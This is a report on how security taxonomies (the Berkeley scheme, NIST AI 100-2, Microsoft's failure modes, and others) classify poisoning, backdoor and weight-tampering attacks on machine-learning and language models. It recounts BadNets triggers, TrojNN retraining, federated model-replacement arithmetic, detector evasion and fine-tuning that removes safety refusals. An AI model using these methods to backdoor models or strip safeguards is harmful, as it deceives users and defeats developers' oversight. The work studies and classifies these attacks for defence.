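# How NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS classify fine-tuning and model-tampering attacks

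## Causative attacks and attacks on a model's weights

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Three widely used public references classify these attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes lists of the main risks in AI applications. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a collection of the methods adversaries use against AI systems. Between 2019 and 2026 the three bodies added entries for poisoned models, compromised model suppliers and the removal of a model's safeguards by further training. Most of these attacks work by changing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in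 training, which determine its behaviour.

From 2006 to 2011, a group centred on the University of California, Berkeley, divided attacks on learning systems into causative attacks, which influence what a system learns, and exploratory attacks, which exploit a trained system without affecting its training. The group was thinking of spam filters and intrusion detectors. An attack on a language model's weights may not count as causative in their sense, because their definition refers to training data and some of today's attacks require no training data.

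### Weights, fine-tuning and refusals

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that its later outputs improve. The resulting behaviour depends on the weights rather than on rules written by a programmer, so anyone who can change the weights can change the behaviour.

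Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, for example to adapt the model to legal drafting or a minority language. It usually costs far less because it starts from a model that already works, so people who can't afford to build a model can often afford to alter one.

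Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In adversarial training, developers create inputs designed to make the model fail and train it to handle them, so that it also refuses when a user tries to trick it. The refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does, unlike input and output filters, which a company may run as separate software. More training can weaken the refusals, and *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites several experiments in which cheap fine-tuning did so.

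### The scheme of 2006 to 2011

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues first set out the scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), using a network intrusion detector as their running example. Barreno, Nelson and two of the same colleagues developed it into a formal game between attacker and defender in *The security of machine learning* (2010). Huang, Joseph and colleagues restated it with one addition in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011).

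The scheme describes an attack along three axes. The first, influence, is what the attacker can do. A causative attacker can affect the data from which the system learns, while an exploratory attacker can only send inputs to the system and perhaps observe its decisions. The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter (a false negative). An availability attack causes so many errors, usually by making the filter block harmless items (false positives), that the system stops being useful. Huang and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the attacker uses the system's responses to infer confidential information. The third axis, specificity, ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few messages to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class.

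One example of a causative attack targets SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns a spam score for each word from labelled email. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described how to attack an organisation that retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on the mail it receives. The attacker sends emails that each contain an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The filter trains on these emails as spam, which raises the spam score of the words in them. Legitimate mail contains many of the same words, so the filter starts to block it. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. The attack emails are very long, so this 1% of messages contains a much larger share of the words. The attack is indiscriminate and violates availability. A spammer who misspells words to get past the same filter carries out an exploratory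 attack on integrity.

Barreno and colleagues gave this definition in 2010: "Causative attacks influence learning with control over training data." The 2006 paper has a similar definition, but a few paragraphs later it describes the adversary more loosely as having "some measure of control over the training of the learner". The two wordings cover the same attacks on a spam filter, where an outsider can affect training only by sending mail. They are not equivalent for a language model. A person who runs the training, and chooses both the algorithm and the examples, clearly fits the looser wording, but fits the stricter one only because they also control the data. A person who edits the weights without any training fits neither very well.

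In the formal game, the defender first picks a learning algorithm, *H*. The attacker then picks one procedure for shaping the training data, *X*, and another for shaping the data on which the system will later run. Training produces the classifier, *f* = *H*(*X*). A causative attacker has both procedures, while an exploratory attacker has only the second. Even a causative attacker can affect *f* only through *X*, which is why Huang and colleagues call the influence on *f* "indirect". In SpamBayes, *f* amounts to a table of word scores and a rule for combining them. The sender of the dictionary emails can raise the scores but cannot edit them directly.

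The Berkeley group also worked mostly with attackers who control part of the data. Barreno and colleagues wrote that it would be hard to see how a system could learn anything useful if an attacker had arbitrary control over all of its data, although they did discuss one family of learning methods for that case. The scheme also largely left out insiders. Huang and colleagues observed that many users of a web-based mail service might be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose, but left this "type of insider threat" to future work. A customer who fine-tunes a company's model is in some ways like that malicious user, and controls the whole fine-tuning set.

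Classifying an attack as causative mattered in practice because particular defences went with the class. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues matched causative attacks with regularisation, a penalty on complicated models that limits how much an attacker can shape the result. They matched exploratory attacks mainly with hiding information. Later work added screening of the training data. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter with and without each candidate email and discarded any email that made the filter markedly worse. In a small preliminary test, this caught every dictionary email and flagged no ordinary spam. But it failed against a targeted causative attack, in which the emails contain words from one future message that the attacker wants blocked, because the damage may not show up when the filter is tested on existing mail.

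### Who can change a language model's weights

A weight-level attack is any attack that changes a model's weights, through training or direct editing. At least five kinds of people can now attempt one, and they differ in how much of the process they control.

| Who | What they control | Which copy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | Some of the examples | The developer's |
| Model supplier | The data, the training and the finished weights | The one the supplier delivers |
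| Fine-tuning customer | The fine-tuning examples | One that the company hosts for the customer |
| Downloader of open weights | The data, the training and the weights | The downloader's own |
| Intruder | Whatever the break-in reaches | The victim's, or a stolen one |

The contributor is the closest counterpart to the SpamBayes attacker. Developers gather training text from across the internet, so a contributor may only need to be able to publish a page. Data poisoning is the corruption of a model by inserting or altering training examples. The 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defined it as a kind of causative attack in which the attacker injects specially crafted points into the training data.

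An attack that comes through a supplier is harder to classify. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) considers a team that adopts a fine-tuned update to a small code-writing model. The supplier, or someone who poisoned the supplier's data, has planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attack is ordinary data poisoning, using training examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's preferred output. But the team receives only the finished weights, so it cannot screen the examples as a SpamBayes user could. It can instead compare the update with clean fine-tunes of the same base model and look for an abnormal change in the weights.

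A malicious supplier can corrupt a model without training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes how an attacker can take a published model, edit its weights directly and redistribute the result. This is model poisoning, the corruption of a model through control of its parameters or training process, a category that researchers developed before language models became common. A user can detect the substitution by comparing the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, with that of the original, though not every user knows to do this. The check does not help when the original supplier is the attacker.

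Fine-tuning customers use a fine-tuning API, which lets them train a company's model on their own examples without receiving its weights. The company keeps the learning algorithm and the customer supplies the data, much as in the Berkeley game. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to the service on 7 May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from its remaining active customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, told existing customers that they could still fine-tune those two OpenAI models through Microsoft.

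Attackers have the most freedom with open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and change the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) and the rest of the training pipeline. This attacker looks for the weights that minimise the model's error on a harmful dataset. The defender in the 2010 paper solves much the same problem, looking for the classifier that minimises error on the training data plus a penalty for complexity. *Gradient Immunity* proposes to limit some of the attacker's control by protecting a small, safety-critical part of the weights, for example by freezing or encrypting it. It does not consider attackers who spend the resources needed to replace the protected part.

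The intruder is so far the least documented of the five. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. A thief would have a private copy of the model, roughly as a downloader does, but of a model its developer meant to keep closed. An intruder who instead altered the weights on the developer's own servers would change the model its users rely on without their knowledge.

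Because of such differences, people classify these attacks in more than one way. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) sorts them by when they happen. It places supply-chain tampering with weights before fine-tuning, and attacks through the training data, the task or the fine-tuning interface during fine-tuning. This suits someone who runs a fine-tuning pipeline and wants to know what to check at each step, but it does not determine which attacks are causative.

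### Taxonomies, catalogues and ranked lists

The three public references are also different kinds of document, so it would be unfair to judge them all by one standard. A taxonomy divides a field into classes by stated criteria, and its classes should cover attacks that nobody has yet carried out. The Berkeley scheme, for example, includes a class for exploratory attacks on availability, even though Barreno and colleagues found few examples against the learning part of a system. They wanted a common language for the subject, and they wanted an attack's class to determine which moves the attacker and defender could make.

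A catalogue of adversary behaviour, such as ATLAS, is based on what attackers, or researchers posing as attackers, have done. One incident normally involves several entries, since an attacker has to prepare, gain access and then cause harm. A ranked list, such as OWASP's, helps people with limited time set priorities. Its compilers can merge two risks or drop one because others have become more pressing, and entries may overlap without causing much trouble.

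A taxonomy classifies the dictionary attack once, as a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. A catalogue might record separately that the attacker obtained a word list and that they got messages into the training set. A ranked list would mainly reflect how much a company that runs a mail filter should worry about the attack. An attack's absence indicates a gap in a taxonomy, a lack of recorded cases in a catalogue, and perhaps only a low priority in a ranked list.

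### A test for reconciling old and new attacks

NIST, OWASP, MITRE and the Berkeley papers give no standard for deciding whether a new entry extends the causative class, so the following sections compare the taxonomies using this report's own test. A taxonomy reconciles an old class with a new attack if it gives a rule that relates the two, the rule yields one answer for each attack, and the answer leads to something useful, such as a defence that works against both. A taxonomy that fails any of these conditions only lists the old and new attacks side by side. A catalogue or ranked list may fail the test and still serve its purpose well.

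Data poisoning, as the 2012 paper defines it, passes the test. The definition relates it to the causative class, and an attacker either has or has not put crafted examples into the training data. Screening for such examples also works, though imperfectly, against different poisoning attacks. The backdoored update is harder to classify. It is causative if the relevant training data is the supplier's. But the team that installed the update did no training, so it cannot use the defence that made the class useful to a SpamBayes user. A rule that covers this attack has to specify whose training counts.

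## How model poisoning became a category before language models

The Berkeley group assumed that defenders train their own models, so that an attacker can attack a model only through its data. By 2017, many users of neural networks did not train their own. Training could take weeks on many processors, so they paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. Researchers began to study attackers who ran the training themselves, altered a model after its training, or submitted changes to the weights instead of data. This work gave the later catalogues much of their vocabulary, although most of the experiments were on image classifiers and none were on large language models.

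### BadNets and outsourced training

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside trainer and gets back the weights. The user tests the network on examples withheld from the trainer and accepts it only if it is accurate enough. A malicious trainer therefore has to deliver a network that does well on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The trainer cannot alter the design, but can add mislabelled examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set the weights by hand.

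Gu and colleagues gave the attacker more control than earlier work on poisoning, which usually assumed an attacker who could influence a fixed share of the data but not change the algorithm. Gu and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for models that are cheap to train, since few people would outsource the training, but not for deep learning.

Their basic method was still data poisoning. In a test on handwritten digits, they copied training images, added a small bright mark to one corner of each copy, and put the copies in the training set with false labels. The resulting networks misread over 99.9% of marked digits as the attacker intended. Their error rate on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered images, so the user would not have detected the attack by testing accuracy.

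A second test used US traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs marked with it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

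Gu and colleagues then considered a user who downloads the US network and retrains its last layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The neurons that detect the trigger are in an earlier layer, so retraining doesn't change them. Accuracy on images with the trigger was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a network retrained from an untampered original. To strengthen the effect, they multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before the user retrained the network. Accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, and accuracy on clean images was 68.3%, compared with 72.7% for the untampered network. The 25-point drop from 70.2%, which they reported as a main result, therefore came partly from editing weights directly. Inspecting every training example would not have revealed that edit.

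### Retraining a finished model

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) assumes an attacker who has a finished model but none of its training data. In its hypothetical example, the attacker downloads a published self-driving network, makes it perform a U-turn whenever a special roadside sign appears, and republishes it. The attack, known as TrojNN, has three steps, which the paper illustrates with a face recogniser.

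The attacker first chooses a shape for the trigger, such as a small logo, and a neuron in the network that responds strongly to that part of the image. The attacker then adjusts the logo's pixels until the neuron's value is far above normal (from 0.1 to 10 in one example). An arbitrary logo hardly worked because it slightly affected many neurons, and amplifying all of those effects spoiled the network's normal behaviour.

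The attacker then makes substitute training data. For each person the network can recognise, the attacker takes an average of unrelated public photographs and adjusts it until the network identifies it as that person with high confidence. The image usually looks nothing like the person, but it works for training. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on pairs of images. One image in each pair is labelled with the correct name. The other is the same image with the logo added, labelled with the name of the person the attacker wants to impersonate.

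The attack took minutes to hours, whereas training the original model usually takes weeks or months. Liu and colleagues attacked five networks, one each for recognising faces, recognising speech, estimating age, judging the attitude of sentences and driving a vehicle. The attack added an average of 2.35% to the error on the original test data. With the trigger present, it succeeded on 96.58% of original inputs and 97.15% of inputs from other sources.

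A TrojNN attacker retrains a model after the developer has finished training it, and controls all the data used in that retraining but not the developer's original training set. As with the backdoored update to a code-writing model, whether the attack is causative depends on whether the attacker's retraining counts as training or only the developer's does.

Other attacks did not retrain the model. In 2018, Dumford and Scheirer studied small changes to a model's weights. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) lists such changes, along with poisoned data, as ways to hide malicious functions in a published model. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Tang, Du and colleagues proposed an attack that involves no training on poisoned data.

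### Model replacement in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train a joint model without sharing their data. For example, phone owners' typing might train a word predictor. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected participants, who train it on their own data and return the changes in its weights. The server then averages these changes. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that this gives every participant direct influence over the joint model. They called attacks that use this influence "model poisoning" and presented them as a new class of poisoning, because earlier attacks had targeted only the training data.

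The server computes the new joint model, *G′*, from the old one, *G*:

*G′* = *G* + (*η*/*n*) Σ(*Lᵢ* − *G*)

*Lᵢ* is the model that participant *i* has trained, *n* is the total number of participants, and *η* is a setting that controls how far the joint model moves in a round. The sum covers the participants selected for that round. An attacker who wants the joint model to become *X* submits:

*L* = (*n*/*η*)(*X* − *G*) + *G*

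For a single weight with *n* = 100, *η* = 1, *G* = 0.5 and a target of *X* = 0.8, an attacker who submits 0.8 moves the joint weight only to 0.503, because the server divides the difference of 0.3 by 100. The attacker instead submits 100 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 30.5. The server divides the difference from *G*, now 30, by 100 and adds the resulting 0.3 to *G*, bringing the weight to 0.8.

The calculation assumes that the other participants' changes cancel out, as they roughly do once the model has nearly finished learning. If those changes instead added up to 0.2, the server would divide that by 100 as well, and the weight would be 0.802. The attacker makes the same calculation for every weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same values of *n* and *η* as in this example when they attacked an image classifier with 2.7 million weights.

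The attacker does not see or alter anyone else's data, and the other participants train correctly on honest examples. The attack still influences learning because the joint model learns partly by averaging participants' submissions, including the attacker's. An email to a spam filter can change a word's score only as far as the learning algorithm allows, but plain averaging does not limit the size of a submission, so one participant can outweigh all the others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that a traditional poisoner controls a significant fraction of the data, while their attacker controls "the entire training process" for one or a few participants.

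In the image test, the attacker wanted the joint model to label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. A single malicious submission raised the success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task, though the backdoor gradually faded. Poisoning only the attacker's own data had no effect in a single round. Over repeated rounds, controlling 1% of participants was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%.

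In a word-prediction test with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough for 50% success. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for how many participants a data poisoner would need. They give 400 in their introduction, which is 50 times as many, and 2.5% of the total, or about 2,000, in their results.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gap in a smaller experiment. One of ten participants tried to make a clothing classifier mistake a particular sandal for a sneaker. When the attacker multiplied their malicious update by ten, the joint model was highly confident in the wrong answer after three rounds. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's own data had no effect, although about 50 poisoned examples can be enough when one party trains on all the data.

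Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that in federated learning, model poisoning "subsumes" data poisoning with false labels, because a participant can directly submit any update that training on mislabelled examples would produce, along with many others. Control over data is then a special case of control over updates, whereas the Berkeley definition uses control over data to define the whole class of attacks. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats the relationship between the two kinds of poisoning as less settled, and suggests that it depends on how many parameters the model has relative to the data.

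The server cannot screen training examples because it never receives them. It could look for outsized submissions such as 30.5, but a privacy technique called secure aggregation hides individual submissions from it. Even without secure aggregation, Bagdasaryan and colleagues could evade detectors by training the malicious model with a penalty for looking unusual. Bhagoji and colleagues tested a server that used Krum, a rule that picks the one submission closest to its neighbours instead of averaging. Krum picked the attacker's submission in 26 of 40 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had more success with a privacy-protecting method that limits each participant's influence, but it only partly stopped the attack and made the joint model less accurate.

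It is less clear how often anyone could carry out such an attack in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than a gradual attack over many rounds.

### From "causative" to "poisoning"

Surveys written in these years had to classify attackers who controlled more than data. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) kept the Berkeley axes and the word "causative". They noted that "poisoning" was the more common name, but did not argue for either word.

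Their treatment of backdoors shows that the old scheme did not fully fit these attacks. They wrote that backdoor attacks manipulate "the training data or the trained model", but their summary table has only two rows for the attacker's capability, test data and training data. They put backdoored and trojaned models in the training-data row. TrojNN fits there only if the data the attacker makes up counts as training data.

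In the 2018 survey *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues kept the term "exploratory" for attacks on a trained model but called the other class attacks on training. They ranked what an attacker might do during training from weakest to strongest: read the training data, inject examples, modify existing examples, or tamper with the learning algorithm. They called the last "logic corruption" and observed that an attacker who manages it controls the model.

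This ranking puts the sender of spam and the malicious trainer in BadNets on one scale. It does not clearly cover TrojNN, whose attacker does not change the developer's algorithm. Papernot and colleagues had already named logic corruption in their 2016 preprint, but they defined poisoning as altering the training dataset. Their detailed discussion covered only changes to labels and inputs. The 2018 version adds that tampering with the algorithm is sometimes easy for an attacker who colludes with an untrusted training component, a situation much like the one in BadNets.

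In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), from Microsoft and Harvard, listed eleven kinds of intentional failure, with separate entries for poisoning, attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, and backdoors. They did not use the word "causative". They wanted a common vocabulary for software developers, security incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. When they tried out an early version, developers and lawyers often equated the failures with familiar attacks such as data theft.

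For each entry, the list therefore records whether the attacker violates the traditional notion of authorised access. Poisoning is listed as no violation, with the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that anyone with an account could corrupt because it learned from its conversations. Supply-chain attacks and backdoors are listed as violations because a trusted party misuses its access. This matters to lawyers because it affects whether anyone can prosecute the attacker under computer-misuse law, although Kumar and colleagues warned that existing law might not fit.

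This criterion separates attacks that share a method. Kumar and colleagues used the stop-sign experiment from BadNets to illustrate backdoors, and the same paper's findings about a public model library to illustrate supply-chain attacks. They did not list the stop-sign backdoor under poisoning, although it came from poisoned training data. This classification suits lawyers and incident responders, who have to establish who abused whose trust, but it gives engineers less information about which defences the attacks have in common. Kumar and colleagues chose not to prescribe defences because, they argued, these depend on the scenario.

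| Source | Name for attacks on learning | Place of backdoored models | Reason for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and Roli | Causative, "more commonly" poisoning | Under control of training data | Common usage |
| Papernot and colleagues | Attacks on training | No separate class; a malicious trainer fits logic corruption | None given |
| Kumar and colleagues | Poisoning, for one of several entries | Separate entries for backdoors and the supply chain | A shared vocabulary for several professions |

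None of the three argued that "causative" was wrong or too narrow. "Poisoning" may have replaced it partly because it names something an attacker does to an object, so writers could extend it from data to models without redefining a class of attacks. But its meaning became less certain. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) gives model poisoning its own heading. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), which is otherwise about corrupted datasets, covers model replacement as a backdoor attack. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) uses "poisoning" for attacks on both data and models.

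Microsoft's list soon reached people who write policy and manage vulnerabilities. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) refers readers to the list's eleven categories and to NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) recommends treating the categories as candidates for the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's public catalogue of general types of software flaw. It also cautions that the list still reflects researchers' focus on attacks on classifiers trained with labelled examples. In 2020, MITRE had also helped to publish the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which became ATLAS.

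## NIST: classifying attacks by the attacker's capability and objective

NIST began its taxonomy in 2019. Its first draft, NISTIR 8269, arranged the field into attacks, defences and consequences. In March 2023 NIST (2023) issued a new draft, numbered AI 100-2. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) wrote the first full edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, which appeared in January 2024. In the second edition, published in March 2025, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) added an entry for removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which they call fine-tuning circumvention.

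### A common language for standards

Both editions aim to give machine-learning researchers and security engineers, who often use different words for the same attack, a common language for later standards and practice guides to draw on. Following the document is voluntary. It does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on the use. It also excludes accidental faults, and it leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies.

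The NIST taxonomy is meant to cover the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, not every attack. By July 2024, a search had found more than 11,354 papers on the subject since 2021. An attack may therefore be missing because the taxonomy has no class for it, or because its authors thought too few people had studied it.

In the 2025 edition, they classify an attack along five dimensions:

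- **System type.** Predictive systems, such as spam filters and image classifiers, assign labels or numbers to inputs. Generative systems, such as language models, produce text, images or other content.
- **Stage.** The attack takes place while the model is being trained or after someone has deployed it.
- **Objective.** The attacker wants to disrupt a system's availability, violate its integrity or compromise privacy. For generative systems there is a fourth objective, misuse enablement.
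- **Capability.** This is what the attacker can control, such as training data or the model's parameters (mostly its weights).
- **Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows the system fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its workings, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between.

NIST combines objectives with capabilities in two diagrams, one for each system type. Each objective is a circle, with the capabilities used to achieve it around the rim and the attack classes attached to the capabilities they require. An attack class is roughly a way of using a capability to achieve an objective. Some classes appear at more than one circle because an attacker can use the same technique for different objectives.

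The dictionary attack on SpamBayes shows how NIST's scheme differs from Berkeley's. The Berkeley group classed it as a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability. Vassilev and colleagues also class it as an availability attack, carried out at the training stage of a predictive system by an attacker who controls training data. They add that the attacker had white-box knowledge. The Berkeley term "causative" combined the time of the attack (during learning) with the means (control over training data). NIST records these separately, so its scheme can also cover attackers who interfere with training by controlling something other than data.

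Both editions list such attackers for predictive systems. The list has six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of test data and of source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit". The last is a restriction, under which the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples. Model control covers an attacker who inserts a trojan trigger into a model, as in TrojNN, or sends malicious updates in federated learning, as in the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. By January 2024, then, NIST had already accepted that an attacker could corrupt a predictive model through its parameters. The 2025 edition extended this to generative models.

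### From source code control to model control

NIST turned to language models gradually. The March 2023 draft had "chatbot" among its keywords, and the January 2024 edition added "generative models" and "large language model". That edition also had a separate taxonomy for generative AI, which listed four attacker capabilities: controlling training data, querying the model, controlling source code, and controlling resources such as web pages that the model reads while in use.

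The 2024 edition did not list model control as a capability. It placed malicious models under source code control, on the ground that open repositories such as Hugging Face let attackers publish them. The same capability covered an attacker who wraps a harmless model in malicious code. Several common file formats for saved models allow a file to run arbitrary code when someone loads it, and the edition covered this danger in a separate subsection. This attack differs from a backdoor in the weights, which needs no malicious code. Malicious code in the file can harm the computer that loads it even if the weights are good.

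The 2025 edition replaced source code control with model control in its list of attacker capabilities for generative AI and dropped the subsection on file formats. It does not directly explain the change. A likely reason is that its supply-chain section covers only attacks that exploit the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning, which code hidden in a file does not. In a talk that spring, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) still warned about these file formats and listed source code control among an attacker's capabilities.

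| | January 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities listed for generative AI | Training data control, query access, resource control, source code control | Training data control, query access, resource control, model control |
| Fourth objective | Abuse | Misuse enablement |
| Safeguard removal by fine-tuning | No entry | Fine-tuning circumvention |
| Attacks in the supply-chain section | Malicious code in model files; poisoning | Data poisoning; model poisoning |
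| Identifiers for attacks | None | An index of numbered entries |
| Authors' institutions | NIST, Northeastern University, Robust Intelligence | NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco, UK AI Security Institute, US AI Safety Institute |

The replacement left a smaller gap, because an attacker who changes a language model's training code has no obvious place on the generative list. The predictive list still includes source code control, which covers an attacker who changes the learning algorithm or a library it depends on. For a language model, such an attack could count as model control, since it changes the parameters, but NIST does not mention this case there.

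For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues define model control as the ability to modify a model's parameters, "such as through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". They say an attacker can use it for model poisoning or for fine-tuning circumvention, which removes refusals or other safety measures built into the model.

This definition groups fine-tuning customers with people who download open weights. Either can end up with a model that behaves differently from the one the developer released. The downloader can change the model more directly, by editing its weights, while the customer can only submit examples. Because NIST defines training data control to include anyone who inserts training examples, the customer has that capability too. The scheme does not specify which of the two capabilities matters more in this case.

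Separating capability from knowledge helps distinguish a fine-tuning customer from someone who downloads the model. Both have model control, but the customer can change the weights without ever seeing them, and so has little more than black-box knowledge. The downloader knows the weights and architecture, though perhaps not the training data. The Berkeley scheme's three axes do not record this difference.

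In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues also observe that a developer's decision to publish a model's weights or offer access through an API affects whether attackers have model control. They dropped the 2024 edition's section on "The Open vs. Closed Model Dilemma", and open weights now appear in the taxonomy mainly as one way for an attacker to gain a capability.

### From abuse to misuse enablement

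The definition of the fourth objective changed more than its new name suggests. The 2024 edition defined an abuse violation as an attacker repurposing a generative system's intended use for their own ends. Its examples were harmful uses of the output, such as promoting hate speech, inciting violence against a group or scaling up cyberattacks. The 2025 edition defined misuse enablement as deliberately circumventing "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use".

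The 2025 definition of misuse enablement depends on whether someone circumvents a restriction, not on whether they cause harm. If someone uses a language model with no safeguards to write hate speech, this is plausibly an abuse violation under the 2024 definition, but it is not misuse enablement because the person has circumvented nothing. If someone fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing and then never uses it, the 2025 definition applies and the 2024 definition may not.

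Vassilev and colleagues say they concentrate on restrictions because attackers often use the same techniques to get around defences against different kinds of misuse. A taxonomy can therefore classify the techniques without listing every prohibited use of a model. This is sensible for a technical standard, because NIST would have found it hard to get agreement on which outputs count as abuse, and an engineer can check whether a refusal still works without settling that question.

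The restrictions NIST has in mind include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains refusals into the weights, and system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's input. A user can get around either with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model produce output it would normally refuse. Fine-tuning circumvention has the same objective but changes the model itself. NIST notes that attackers may target safety training to recover harmful capabilities that a developer has tried to curb.

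The word "deliberately" excludes accidents. A 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which NIST cites for fine-tuning circumvention, states in its title that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to!" A customer who fine-tunes a model for ordinary work and unknowingly weakens its refusals has not carried out an attack in NIST's sense, but the model may be in much the same condition as one that an attacker has altered.

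The "owner" is also harder to identify once a developer has published the weights. A company that hosts a model for fine-tuning customers plainly owns the system and can restrict it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer could reasonably claim to own that system, and would then be removing their own restrictions. Vassilev and colleagues name open weights under model control, so they evidently meant to include them, and "owner" presumably refers to the original developer.

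Only part of the old abuse category moved to the new one. The 2024 edition had a subsection on abuse through indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model will read. The 2025 edition drops that subsection and classifies the use of hidden instructions to spread misleading information or recommend fraudulent products as an integrity violation, because the attacker is turning the system against its user. The 2025 edition still lists "abuse" among its keywords.

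### The new authors and their stated reasons

Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined the original four authors for the 2025 edition. The UK and US governments had set up the institutes to study the risks of advanced AI, and the misuse of capable models was one of their main concerns. The edition also cites draft NIST guidance on how developers should manage the risk of their models being misused. It seems likely that the new authors influenced the change from "abuse" to "misuse" and the attention to fine-tuning, but the document does not show who wrote what and states that all the authors contributed equally.

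NIST's public explanations focused on other changes. In a bulletin, NIST announced the new index and wrote that the new edition updated and restructured the section on generative AI to reflect recent developments and how businesses were using the technology. In his talk, Vassilev listed updates on the main classes of attack, AI agents, supply chains and benchmark datasets. He gave the new definition of misuse but did not name fine-tuning circumvention.

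Elsewhere in his slides, Vassilev discussed fine-tuning and open models under integrity violations. He warned that fine-tuning may be susceptible to poisoning and that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". Both warnings concern victims who want a sound model and get a corrupted one, not people who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. The talk suggests that NIST was still presenting weight-level attacks mainly as a danger to a model's users, even after its taxonomy had begun to cover attackers who alter a model for their own use.

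NIST planned to update the document every year, working with the two institutes, industry and academia (NIST, 2025). More than twenty months later, in early December 2026, NIST's publication page for the 2025 edition listed no successor. In April 2025 NIST had replaced the file to update the authors' affiliations and improve the figure descriptions, and in June it noted an error in the index that it might fix in a later revision.

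### An entry without an identifier

The index gives most attacks a number beginning with NISTAML. The next two digits identify a broad heading: .01 for availability, .02 for integrity, .03 for privacy, .04 for misuse and .05 for supply-chain attacks. A third digit identifies the attack; for example, .023 is backdoor poisoning. Vassilev said in his talk that these numbers would let other documents refer to attacks precisely. He also hoped that companies would build products that check compliance against them and that universities would use them to design courses.

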